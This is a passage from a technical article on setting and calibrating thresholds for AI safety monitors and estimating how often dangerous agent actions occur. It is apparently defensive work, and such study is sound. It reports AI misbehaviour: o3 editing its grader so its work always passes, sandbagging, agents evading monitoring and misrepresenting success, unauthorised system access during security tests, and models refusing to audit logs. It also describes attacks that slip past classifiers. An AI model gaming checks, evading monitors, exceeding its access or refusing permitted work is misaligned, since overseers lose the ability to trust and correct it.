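|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 500,000 | 11,680 | 48 | 2.27 |
| Ten times as many dangerous actions | 500,500 | 12,360 | 190 | 1.50 |
| All harmless scores rise by 0.022 | 508,800 | 12,360 | 51 | 2.28 |
| 5.8% more actions, same base rate | 529,200 | 12,360 | 50 | 2.27 |
| A miss becomes ten times as costly | 500,000 | 11,680 | 48 | 1.50 |

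More traffic is the easiest cause to identify, because the company can count its agents' actions and calculate the alert rate. If traffic is the cause, the threshold should stay where it is unless the reviewers run out of time. Higher stakes are the hardest to notice from the monitor, because they don't change its scores. If one team gives the agents access to a production database, the people who set the threshold won't know unless somebody tells them.

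That leaves the surge and the score shift, which call for very different thresholds and produce the same number of alerts.

### Estimating the base rate from the alert rate

The alert rate is the denominator of the formula for precision, *b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*, where *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. Solving for *b* gives:

base rate = (alert rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

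Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the surge, it gives (1.236% − 1.160%) / (76.7% − 1.160%), or about 0.1%, which is correct. But if the false-positive rate has instead drifted to 1.23% and the company still uses 1.16%, the formula also gives 0.1%, ten times the true figure.

The estimator is much less sensitive to errors in the false-positive rate when the thing it measures is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used it on a scanner for security flaws in add-ons for AI agents. The scanner flagged 26.1% of the add-ons, and the correction raised the estimate only to 26.5%. For rare events, small errors in the false-positive rate can dominate the result. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 5.3% of 225 pregnant participants tested positive for HIV. The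 correction lowers this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty arises because the test's false-positive rate was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

In the worked example, the surge raises the alert rate by only 0.07 percentage points. To measure the false-positive rate with a standard error of half that, the company would need about 100,000 actions it knows are harmless. Alerts from a past quiet period could give a good estimate, but only of the false-positive rate at that time.

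The formula can also give impossible estimates. In the example, chance variation in the number of false alarms would make the estimated base rate negative on about a quarter of ordinary days. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to an AI classifier, sets negative estimates to zero. That is reasonable if they are occasional, but Edwards and colleagues point out that an impossible estimate may mean the assumed error rates are wrong. A long run of negative estimates would be a good reason to measure the false-positive rate again.

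A very low alert rate isn't reassuring if the monitor misses most of what it should catch. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an AI judge that found only about a fifth of the defects in conversations with customer-facing agents. On one set of conversations the judge flagged nothing, so no correction could recover the true rate. In *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, the judge instead flags too much. *ScopeBench* therefore counts the violations that a program can verify, applies the correction only to the remaining cases, and treats the corrected figure as a secondary result.

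*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) handles rare events in a more useful way. It searched police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, which appear in about one report in a thousand, and applied the correction only within a small group of reports where true cases were far more common.

A monitor's operator can do something similar by counting actions that score well above the threshold. In the table, the surge raises the number of actions scoring 4.00 or more from 48 to 190, while the drift in harmless scores raises it only to 51. The company can keep 4.00 as a fixed measuring point separate from its review threshold, so the count doesn't jump whenever somebody changes the threshold. But only about 16% of dangerous actions score that high, so a surge of less suspicious-looking ones could go unnoticed.

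### Using the whole distribution of scores

Counting alerts discards most of the information in the scores, but label-shift methods use more of it. In machine learning, "label shift" means a change in how common each category is while the members of each category look the same as before.

One such method comes from Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002). It needs a monitor that reports probabilities, and works by repetition:

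1. Start with the old base rate, 0.01% in the example.
2. Use it to calculate the probability that each new action is dangerous.
3. Average those probabilities, and take the average as the new base rate.
4. Repeat until the answer stops changing.

In the surge, the first round raises the estimate to about 0.018%, and further rounds bring it to about 0.1%. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes the procedure as a form of maximum likelihood estimation, which looks for the base rate that makes the observed scores most probable. On an ordinary day in the example, the scores would give a standard error of about 0.003 percentage points, compared with 0.014 from the alert count alone. This assumes that the company knows the exact score distributions for harmless and dangerous actions.

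*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a method that doesn't require reliable probabilities. Its hypothetical example is a pneumonia detector that flags 0.1% of patients for months and then 5% in January. The method first uses labelled data to measure how often the detector puts cases from each true category into each predicted category. It then finds the mix of true categories that would produce the new predictions. With two categories this is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, but the method also handles several, so a company could estimate the rates of data theft and sabotage separately. The estimates become less precise when the detector confuses the categories.

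Lipton and colleagues also note that when the base rate keeps changing, averaging over a longer recent period gives a more precise but less current estimate.

All these methods depend on the cases in each category looking the same as before. This is often plausible in medicine, because a flu outbreak makes flu more common without changing its symptoms much. It is less plausible for misuse, because a surge may well come from people who have found a new technique.

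The company can partly test the assumption. Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the old labelled data to match the estimated base rate and checking whether it then resembles the new data. In the table, the drift puts an extra 8,800 actions above 0, while chance changes that number by only about 500. If dangerous actions caused the increase, there would have to be about 17,500 more of them, and they would also put about 2,800 actions above 4.00. The company sees only 51, so the scores of harmless actions must have moved.

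However, if a new security-testing team started running 900 harmless commands a day that looked exactly like attacks, the scores would be the same as in the surge. No statistical method could tell the two apart without somebody examining the actions.

### When the monitor's error rates change

A new model is an obvious reason to suspect a score shift. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI judges grade two models' answers to the same questions. Fiedler measured each judge's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate, which is the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula. On biology questions, this difference was 0.38 for one judge on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. When Fiedler used one model's error rates to correct the results for both, the more accurate model appeared worse in one comparison. A company that replaces its agents' model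 should therefore remeasure the monitor's error rates before it trusts any estimate of the new model's base rate.

Updating the monitor can cause the same problem. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to software that scores chest X-rays for tuberculosis. The median score rose from 0.35 to 0.61, and at the old threshold the false-positive rate rose from 54% to 77%. A new threshold restored the intended detection rate of 90%, but the false-positive rate was not significantly lower than the old version's. When an update shifts the scores like this, the threshold should be adjusted to match, even if the disease is as common as before.

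A shift that makes dangerous actions look harmless is more worrying. Suppose all 1,000 dangerous actions in the surge use a new trick that lowers their mean score from 3 to 1. The monitor now catches only about 102 of them. It raises 11,694 alerts, almost the same number as on an ordinary day, and the Rogan-Gladen formula with the old detection rate gives a base rate estimate of 0.012%.

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) fed 22 attacks that had evaded a safety classifier into a stream of ordinary prompts. A detector tracking that classifier's scores missed the change in 38 of 40 runs, because most of the attacks scored like safe text. A second classifier, which the attacks had not targeted, gave most of them high scores, but a detector tracking its scores still raised the alarm in only 14 of 40 runs. Lowering the first classifier's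 threshold would do little against such attacks. The company needs a better monitor or a second one, and it has to look at actions that the first monitor passed to discover this.

### Reviewing actions that the monitor did not flag

The most direct check is to have somebody review a random sample of unflagged actions. This requires no assumptions about the scores, but the sample has to be large.

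During the surge, with the threshold still at 2.27, about 233 of the 987,640 unflagged actions each day are dangerous, or about 1 in 4,200. A reviewer who checked 1,000 of them would have a 79% chance of finding no dangerous ones. The company would need to review about 12,700 unflagged actions without finding a dangerous one to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 4,200.

A sample of 12,700 exceeds the review team's capacity of 12,000 alerts a day. At 1,000 random reviews a day, it would take nearly two weeks, and the result would be an average over that period. On ordinary days, when about 1 unflagged action in 42,500 is dangerous, a sample this size would contain at least one dangerous action about a quarter of the time. Finding one is therefore weak evidence of a surge, but finding three or four would be much stronger evidence.

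The company can learn more from its reviews by sampling some scores more heavily. In the surge, 71% of the missed actions score between 1.50 and 2.27, a band that contains about 6% of unflagged actions. Around 1 in 330 actions in the band is dangerous, so reviewing about 1,000 of them and finding none dangerous would be enough to show that the band's rate is lower than that. To estimate the overall rate, the company has to weight each reviewed action by the number of actions it represents. If reviewers look at 1 in 50 actions in the band and 1 in 1,000 below it, each dangerous action they find counts as 50 if it was in the band and 1,000 if it was below. *Counting the Uncounted* used weights of this kind to check its classifier.

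Some of the sample should still come from the lowest scores. If a new trick makes dangerous actions look entirely harmless, those actions will score lowest, and reviewers who look only near the threshold may never see them.

### Verification bias

If reviewers look only at alerts, every dangerous action they know about will be one the monitor caught, so the measured detection rate will be 100% no matter how many the monitor misses. This is an extreme form of verification bias, which occurs when the monitor's result affects which cases people check.

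*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) shows how large the bias can be with a hypothetical cancer scan. Of 500 patients, 100 have abnormal scans. Doctors biopsy 75 of these and find cancer in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find 5 more cancers. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. If cancer was equally common in the patients with the same scan result who had no biopsy, there were about 67 cancers among the 100 patients with abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 with normal scans. The corrected detection rate is 67 out of 117, or 57%. The same correction lowers the false-positive rate from 42% to 9%, so using only the biopsied patients overstated both rates.

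The correction depends heavily on the small number of cancers among normal scans. With two such cancers instead of five, the corrected detection rate would be 77%, with one 87%, and with none 100%. Cronin and Vickers conclude that the standard corrections are inadequate for screening programmes, which normally find very few missed cases.

The same is true of monitors. Suppose that in the surge the company reviews every alert, plus 1,000 random unflagged actions. If it finds no dangerous actions among the 1,000, which is the most likely result, it will estimate that the monitor detects 100% of dangerous actions. If it finds one, that action represents about 988 dangerous actions among all the unflagged ones, and the estimate drops to 44%. The true rate is 77%. A company with a sample this small should report a range instead of a single figure.

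The way unchecked cases are counted can also change the estimated base rate. Chen and colleagues cite a tuberculosis survey in Lesotho in which different ways of counting people without a confirmed result gave prevalence estimates from 0.83% to 2.72%. They recommend testing everyone in a validation study, or testing a random sample of those with low scores and weighting the results accordingly.

### Detecting a change with CUSUM

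Random review is slow, so a company will probably also want an automatic signal that something has changed. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that such monitoring should be a central tool for deployed language models, because prompts, users, software tools and the models themselves keep changing.

The simplest signal would be a single day with an unusually high number of alerts. Suppose that changes in the agents' work make the daily number vary with a standard deviation of 680. The surge raises the average by the same amount, from 11,680 to 12,360. A rule that flags any day at least three standard deviations above the usual average would take about 44 days to detect the surge.

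The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for factory inspection, adds up evidence from many slightly unusual days:

1. Choose an allowance, usually half the change that the company wants to detect. Here that is 340 alerts, which gives a reference level of 12,020.
2. Each day, subtract the reference level from the number of alerts and add the result to a running total.
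3. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero, so that a long quiet period can't hide a later increase.
4. Investigate when the total passes a fixed limit. Here the limit is four standard deviations, or 2,720.

The first six days of a surge might look like this:

| Day | Alerts | Alerts minus 12,020 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,500 | 480 | 480 |
| 2 | 11,900 | −120 | 360 |
| 3 | 13,100 | 1,080 | 1,440 |
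| 4 | 12,300 | 280 | 1,720 |
| 5 | 12,900 | 880 | 2,600 |
| 6 | 12,600 | 580 | 3,180 |

The total passes the limit on the sixth day, although no single day was very unusual.

A higher limit produces fewer false triggers but a longer delay. If daily counts are independent and follow a bell curve, a limit of four standard deviations gives a false trigger about once every 340 days and takes about 8 days on average to detect the surge. With a limit of five, false triggers come about once every 930 days, and detection takes about 10 days. On each of the two extra days, a company that keeps its threshold at 2.27 instead of 1.50 misses another 166 dangerous actions. *To Compare Time-Weighted Graphs to Evaluate the Inclination of the Acetabular Component*, a guide to such charts in hip surgery, gives four to five as the usual range for the limit.

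*Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) describes the theory behind this trade-off. In 1971 Gary Lorden showed that if the running total adds up log-likelihood ratios, a limit equal to the logarithm of the desired time between false triggers is high enough to achieve that time. He also showed that CUSUM's worst-case delay is close to the smallest possible when false triggers are very rare.

Small changes take much longer to detect. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026), which uses CUSUM to spot AI services whose accuracy has dropped, gives the rule that delay grows with the inverse square of the change, so halving the change makes the delay about four times as long. Leong's simulation results roughly fit this rule. CUSUM needed 88 prompts to detect the change when 12% of prompts came from a new, more suspicious-looking source, and 931 when 4% did.

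A more informative score also shortens the delay. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) tries to detect when a language model starts making things up. CUSUM with a learned score took 11 to 13 tokens (word fragments) to detect this in the cases it caught, while a simpler detector with the same false-alarm rate took 31. In the worked example, the company would do better to run CUSUM on the number of actions scoring at least 4.00 than on all alerts.

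CUSUM also needs a stable baseline of normal traffic, which may be hard to get. Leong calibrated a different drift detector on harmless prompts from one source, then tested it on harmless prompts from five. Its false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, then fell to 2.6% after recalibration on the mixed traffic. In two runs of the same test on CUSUM, one showed hardly any change and the other produced constant false alarms. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that in long conversations the models' performance began to decline at the first turn, even in the conversations meant to represent normal behaviour. As a result, for one measure, most versions of the detector had no limit that kept false alarms to 5%.

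Even a correct trigger shows only that something has changed. Before moving the threshold, the company still has to check the traffic, the shape of the score distribution and a sample of actions. Xie adds that the old calibration may no longer hold after a real change, so the operator may have to rebuild it.

### Separate triggers for lowering and raising the threshold

Suppose the company switches between two thresholds, 2.27 for ordinary days and 1.50 for surges. The two have the same total cost at a base rate of about 0.033%, or 333 dangerous actions a day. One simple rule would be to use 1.50 whenever the estimated base rate is above 0.033% and 2.27 whenever it is below.

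But if the true base rate stays near 0.033%, random variation will push the estimate above the line on some days and below it on others. The company would change its threshold about every second day, and its reviewers would face about 12,000 alerts one day and 67,000 the next.

The company could avoid this by using two triggers, lowering the threshold to 1.50 when the estimated base rate rises above 0.05% and returning to 2.27 only when the estimate falls below 0.02%. If it estimates the base rate each day from the number of actions scoring 4.00 or more, it would then switch only about twice a year at a true rate of 0.033%. The drawback is that the company sometimes keeps the worse threshold for longer. While the base rate is between the two triggers, the resulting loss is equivalent to at most about 28,000 false alarms a day, compared with 110,000 for ignoring the full surge.

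The two triggers can require different strengths of evidence. Levecke, Coffeng and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of the required performance*, studied programmes that give deworming drugs more or less often depending on how common infection is. Programmes using imperfect tests can't make that decision reliably when the true infection rate is close to a trigger. With 500 people, a test that is right 80% of the time and a trigger at 50% infected, the uncertain range is about 47% to 56%. Levecke and colleagues allow only a 5% chance of cutting treatment too early, but a 10% or 25% chance of treating more often than necessary, because infections may return if treatment stops too soon.

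When a miss is much worse than a false alarm, a monitor's operator could reason the same way and demand more evidence before raising the threshold than before lowering it. CUSUM makes this fairly easy. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* explains that charts of surgeons' results can keep one running total for deterioration and another for improvement. The operator could set a stricter limit for the total that leads to a higher threshold.

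### When misusers respond to the threshold

So far we have assumed that the base rate changes for reasons unrelated to the threshold. That is plausible for an agent's honest mistakes, but people who misuse a system may try less often when they expect the monitor to catch them. A low base rate could then be a result of the low threshold, and might rise if the company raised the threshold.

Economists study this kind of situation with inspection games. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes a version in which a person can break a rule or obey it, and an inspector can check or not. A person who breaks the rule gains *g*, but receives a penalty *p* if the inspector checks. The inspector loses *k* by checking and earns a reward *r* if the check uncovers a violation.

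No fixed pair of choices is stable. If everybody obeyed, the inspector would stop checking, and if the inspector never checked, people would start breaking the rule. In equilibrium, people break the rule with probability *k*/*r* and the inspector checks with probability *g*/*p*. The violation rate therefore depends on the inspector's costs and rewards, and a harsher penalty reduces checking but not violations. If a check costs 1 and catching a violation is worth 1,000, the equilibrium violation rate is 1 in 1,000. If violations become ten times as harmful, and catching one is worth ten times as much, the rate falls to 1 in 10,000, because checking is now worthwhile even when violations are rarer.

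This result depends on strong assumptions. In the basic game a check always reveals the truth, whereas monitors miss things and raise false alarms. Ishikawa and Fontanari also show that when people gradually copy whatever has worked for others, the rates of violations and checks can rise and fall in cycles instead of settling down. In small populations, chance can eventually eliminate violations or make them universal, and high penalties then do make a difference.

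The same cycles could occur at a company with two triggers. It lowers its threshold during a surge, misuse falls, the estimated base rate drops below the lower trigger, and the company raises the threshold again. If misuse fell because people expected the monitor to catch them, it will probably return.

One remedy is for the company to commit in advance to keeping a lower threshold for a fixed period, even if misuse seems to have stopped. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) supports a similar approach. In its model, an inspector with a limited number of inspections to spread over time can deter violations for as long as inspections remain by committing to a random schedule. After the fixed period, the company could raise the threshold for a small random share of accounts before changing it for the rest, and compare the rates of misuse in the two groups by randomly reviewing both at the same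 rate.

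## Tests of AI monitors on labelled data

To set a threshold or estimate a base rate, a company needs to know its monitor's detection and false-positive rates. It usually measures them on labelled data, meaning actions or conversations that people or other AI systems have sorted into dangerous and harmless. Tests published in 2026 suggest keeping a monitor's false-positive rate under a chosen cap is fairly easy. Predicting what share of its alerts will be correct in real use is much harder, mainly because dangerous cases are far more common in the tests than in real use.

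### Thresholds with a guarantee

Capping the false-positive rate is simple in the worked example because the operator knows exactly how harmless actions score. Real operators have only a sample of harmless actions, and a threshold that flags 1% of the sample may flag 1.5% of future harmless actions. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested two ways to allow for this difference in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*.

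Their monitor scores a model's output step by step and raises an alarm the first time a score reaches the threshold. A step can be a word fragment, a line of reasoning or a turn in a conversation. A harmless sequence counts as a false alarm if any of its steps triggers the monitor, so the cap on false alarms applies to a whole task or conversation instead of a single action. The cap therefore accounts for the build-up of false alarms that Gao calculated for long tasks.

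One of the two methods is conformal risk control. It needs a calibration set with *n* harmless sequences. If *F* is the share of them that a threshold flags and *ε* is the cap, the operator picks the lowest threshold for which:

(*n* / (*n* + 1)) × *F* + 1 / (*n* + 1) ≤ *ε*

This amounts to adding one imaginary harmless sequence to the set and counting it as a false alarm. With 999 harmless sequences and a cap of 1%, the threshold may flag at most 9 of them, because 9 plus the imaginary one makes 10 out of 1,000. With fewer than 99 harmless sequences, no threshold can meet a 1% cap.

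This works because, if the next harmless sequence comes from the same source as the 999 others, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when they are all ranked by highest score. The monitor flags it only if it ranks in the top 10, which has a probability of 1%.

However, this guarantee holds only on average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. With 999 sequences, about 46% of those sets would give a threshold with a true false-positive rate above 1%.

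The other method gives a stronger guarantee. For each threshold, the operator calculates an upper confidence bound *U*, which the true false-positive rate exceeds with a probability of at most *δ*, and picks the lowest threshold for which:

*U* ≤ *ε*

With *δ* at 5% and the formula that Schirmer and colleagues use for the bound, the threshold can flag at most 3 of the 999 harmless sequences, instead of 9. If each sequence were a single action from the worked example, the threshold would be about 2.75 instead of 2.37, and the monitor would catch 60% of dangerous actions instead of 74%. More data shrinks this difference. With 99,999 harmless sequences, the upper bound allows about 930 false alarms and conformal risk control allows 999.

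An operator can cap the miss rate in the same way, using dangerous sequences and picking the highest threshold that meets the cap. Schirmer and colleagues know of no earlier monitoring tool for language models that guarantees this. The formula for conformal risk control requires at least 19 dangerous sequences for a 5% cap on misses and at least 99 for a 1% cap. Anthropic tested Claude Code's auto mode on 52 real dangerous actions, too few to guarantee a miss rate below about 2%.

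### A single threshold against sequential tests

Schirmer and colleagues first tried the methods on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of them and Mistral-7B, a much weaker model, solved 26%. The monitor had to flag wrong solutions while the model was still writing them, using scores from another model that judged each step.

Two further experiments dealt with harmful content. In one, Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, scored conversations in which testers had tried to make a model misbehave. In the other, a small model trained on examples from FineHarm, a collection of single exchanges, scored exchanges from the same collection.

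The rival method, e-valuator (Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025), is a sequential test that uses the whole history of scores instead of only the latest one. After each step, it estimates the likelihood ratio of that history, which is the optimal test statistic under the Neyman-Pearson lemma. One version raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 1 divided by the cap, or 20 for a cap of 5%. If the ratio were exact, a good sequence would have at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however long it ran. The other version takes its cut-off from calibration data.

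All the monitors stayed within their false-alarm caps except the version of e-valuator with the fixed cut-off. It exceeded caps of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions, probably because it has to estimate the ratio.

The best method for detection varied by dataset. On MATH, the threshold from the upper confidence bound roughly matched the calibrated e-valuator, and conformal risk control caught somewhat more than that threshold. The calibrated e-valuator did best on the testers' conversations, and the single thresholds did best on FineHarm.

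The single thresholds were also faster. On MATH, they flagged wrong solutions about halfway through on average, much earlier than e-valuator did. The comparison is a little unfair because each monitor's average covers only the sequences it caught, so a monitor that caught only the obvious cases could look very fast.

The quality of the scores seems to matter more than the choice between these methods. Detection came close to 100% on FineHarm but stayed below 80% on the testers' conversations, where Llama Guard had no special training. Schirmer and colleagues also tried replacing the step-judging model with Mistral's own confidence in each word, which takes almost no compute to collect. With this replacement, detection at a false-alarm rate of about 30% fell from over 90% to about 50%.

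### Which changes break the guarantee

The cap on false alarms still holds if only the base rate changes, because it concerns only harmless sequences. Schirmer and colleagues formally assume that the calibration data and later traffic come from the same distribution, which would not be true after a change in the base rate. But the argument about ranks only requires harmless sequences to keep coming from the same distribution. Similarly, a cap on misses only requires the distribution of dangerous sequences to stay the same. Either guarantee can hold even if the cap is no longer sensible.

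A score shift breaks the guarantee, because it makes the next harmless sequence more likely to rank near the top. Longer tasks can have a similar effect even if the scores of individual steps don't change. If 1% of harmless 50-step tasks set off an alarm and the steps are independent, about 2% of harmless 100-step tasks will too. A company should therefore recalibrate when its new model works for longer before stopping.

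The two kinds of change are easy to confuse. When Schirmer and colleagues capped misses instead of false alarms, the false-alarm rate (the proportion of correct solutions that the monitor flags) was higher for Claude than for Mistral. They associate this with Claude's larger share of correct solutions, but that share is a base rate and has no direct effect on the false-alarm rate. It could have an indirect effect, because Claude produces fewer wrong solutions for calibration and a smaller sample makes the threshold more cautious. But Claude's wrong solutions probably also look more like its correct ones, which would raise the false-alarm rate too.

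### Precision outside the test

A monitor can stay within its cap and still produce mostly false alarms. Three tests of monitors meant for practical use show how much this depends on the base rate.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests a method in which Claude judges each conversation right after responding. A short added instruction has Claude state whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should look at it, and whether Claude refused. In the paper's test on Claude Fable 5, at a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

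Self-assessment takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the increase at under 2%. It also reports a test of four model sizes in which detection rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest, at the same 1% false-positive rate. Lowering the threshold would have raised the false-positive rate, so the larger models are better monitors.

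Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested AI models as auditors of agents' logs. They used a collection from METR, which evaluates AI models, in which people had labelled cases of reward hacking (cheating to get a better score on a task) and sandbagging (hiding an ability). In one case of reward hacking, OpenAI's o3 edited the function that graded its work so that its work would always pass. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to audit the logs.

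OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, which appears to describe the same study, reports a 98% detection rate for GPT-5 on reward hacking and about 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. With a 5% false-positive rate, that ratio would mean about 3% of the logs contained reward hacking.

The third monitor is the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. If the 10,000 real actions and the 52 dangerous ones in Anthropic's test were pooled, the classifier would catch about 43 dangerous actions and raise about 40 false alarms, a precision of about 52%.

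The base rate in real use depends on what counts as dangerous. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a Transluce study of 8,600 real coding-agent sessions, found a severe case of evading monitoring in about 2% of sessions and a severe case of misrepresenting success in about 2%. More serious events are much rarer. In four known cases, Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases. The search found those four again and no others as severe, a rate of about one in 120 million transcripts.

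The table shows precision calculated from the published rates. For Schirmer and colleagues' monitor on Mistral's solutions, it gives rough figures at a 30% false-alarm rate.

| Monitor | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision if 50% of cases are bad | Precision if 2% are bad | Precision if 0.01% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 83% | 0.4% | 99.5% | 81% | 2% |
| Self-assessment | 78% | 1% | 99% | 61% | 0.8% |
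| AI auditors, reward hacking | 98% | 5% | 95% | 29% | 0.2% |
| AI auditors, sandbagging | 80% | 5% | 94% | 25% | 0.2% |
| Step-judging monitor, MATH | 90% | 30% | 75% | 6% | 0.03% |

The rows use different units, such as single actions and whole conversations, so they can't be used to rank the monitors. They also show that the detection rate has little effect on precision when dangerous cases are rare. Self-assessment misses far more cases than the auditors miss for reward hacking, yet its precision is about four times as high at a base rate of 0.01%.

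Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case of it. Estimating prevalence still requires an accurate false-positive rate, because small errors in that rate can distort the Rogan-Gladen estimate when bad behaviour is rare.

### Passing alerts to a second monitor

Low precision matters less if an alert only triggers a closer look by another AI system. In Anthropic's search, the first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed those transcripts, which were far too many for people to read, and the search found four incidents.

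Anthropic gives the same reasoning for its constitutional classifiers, which screen conversations with Claude. A first classifier that takes little compute passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one instead of refusing them. The first classifier can therefore use a lower threshold, with a higher false-positive rate, without annoying users.

OpenAI's internal system, which the company described in October 2026, has four automated layers:

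- Layer 0: probes that read the model's internal activity
- Layer 1: a model that reviews the agent's conduct
- Layer 2: an agent that investigates
- Layer 3: a further automated investigation

If each monitoring layer sees only what the previous one flagged, a dangerous action reaches a person only when every layer flags it. Four layers that each catch 90% of the dangerous actions they see would together catch only about 66%, assuming their mistakes are independent.

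According to a press summary of OpenAI's account, the system also passes on a random 5% of unflagged actions. This is the random check from the previous section, on a scale that human reviewers could not manage. In the worked example, 5% would be about 49,400 unflagged actions a day, including about one missed dangerous action on an ordinary day and about 12 in the surge. A perfect second reviewer could therefore notice the surge within a day or two. A real one would also raise about 200 false alarms a day from this sample at auto mode's rate of 0.4%, and somebody would have to tell them apart from the 12 dangerous actions.

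AI reviewers can also share the mistakes of the agents they check. METR used AI to read about 1,300 transcripts from agents involved in a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Hall and Thompson, METR warned that one reviewing model, GPT-5.6 Sol, often uncritically accepted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. Adding more layers of similar models would do little to correct this problem.

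### Incidents that somebody had already noticed

According to a press summary, OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current internal traffic. The summary gives detection rates on the recorded incidents of 79.6% for urgent alerts, 90.3% for security review and 91.4% for misalignment review.

These figures aren't enough to calculate precision without the matching false-positive rates, but they can be used to work out how low those rates would have to be. If 0.01% of actions were dangerous and OpenAI wanted half of its urgent alerts to be correct, the false-positive rate for urgent alerts could be at most about 0.008%. For one in ten misalignment reviews to be correct, the limit would be about 0.08%, a fifth of auto mode's rate.

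The detection rates are probably also too high. The test includes only incidents that a person or an earlier monitor noticed, which is the verification bias that Cronin and Vickers described. Incidents that nobody noticed may be harder to detect.

Anthropic's search found all four incidents again, but a search that detects only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The company had also missed one of them at first because its original scan of about 141,000 transcripts left out some in which Claude had internet access, and no choice of threshold lets a monitor catch incidents in logs it never receives.

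Detection rates also usually give every incident the same weight. When OpenAI replayed a small set of past sessions in which a model had misbehaved, its new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged all the misses to be low-severity. In one miss, the model connected to other live machines belonging to the person it was working for, and tried but failed to reach some belonging to other employees. The severity of that miss depends partly on what was on those machines. A company that bases its cost ratio on its worst incidents needs a detection rate for incidents of that kind, and a small test may contain hardly any.

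### Labels from another classifier

The 78% for self-assessment is its rate of agreement with a stronger classifier, which also makes mistakes. When harm is rare, most of the stronger classifier's flags could be false positives. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are harmful, and the stronger classifier flags 90 of them along with 0.1% of the harmless ones. It then flags about 1,090 conversations, of which about 8% are harmful. Self-assessment could agree with 78% of those flags and still miss every harmful conversation.

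That is an extreme case, and the error can also be in the opposite direction. If self-assessment flags a harmful conversation that the stronger classifier missed, the test counts it as a false positive. This probably happens, since Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. According to 凤凰网, it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer.

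The best way to find out which error is larger would be for people to review a random sample of the conversations on which the two classifiers disagree, and some on which they agree, because both classifiers may be wrong.

### Synthetic cases

Real dangerous actions are scarce, so developers often create synthetic examples. Auto mode missed 17% of real dangerous actions but, at the same threshold, only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data. The 95% confidence interval for the real figure, from about 9% to 30%, is entirely above 5.7%. The synthetic cases may have been easier to recognise because they were artificial, or data theft may be easier to recognise than the real cases, in which the agent went further than the user had asked.

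The sandbagging cases in METR's collection are mostly artificial too. Typically, METR told a model to sabotage a task and then removed the instruction from the model's written reasoning. A model that hid an ability without being told to might produce quite different reasoning, so it isn't clear that auditors would catch 80% of such cases.

Synthetic tests can be just as misleading about false alarms. Anthropic tested a classifier for questions about nuclear weapons on synthetic data and reported a detection rate of 94.8%, no false positives, and 96.2% accuracy overall. The company took this to suggest that the classifier would not flag legitimate discussions. However, the figures imply that nearly three quarters of the test questions were dangerous, while Anthropic describes nuclear conversations as rare.

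If a monitor produces no false positives on 100 harmless test questions, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%. If one question in 10,000 were dangerous, the monitor's precision could then be as low as 0.3%. To show that the false-positive rate is below 0.01%, a developer would need about 30,000 harmless questions without a false positive, and those questions would have to resemble the ones people really ask.

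### Attackers who try again

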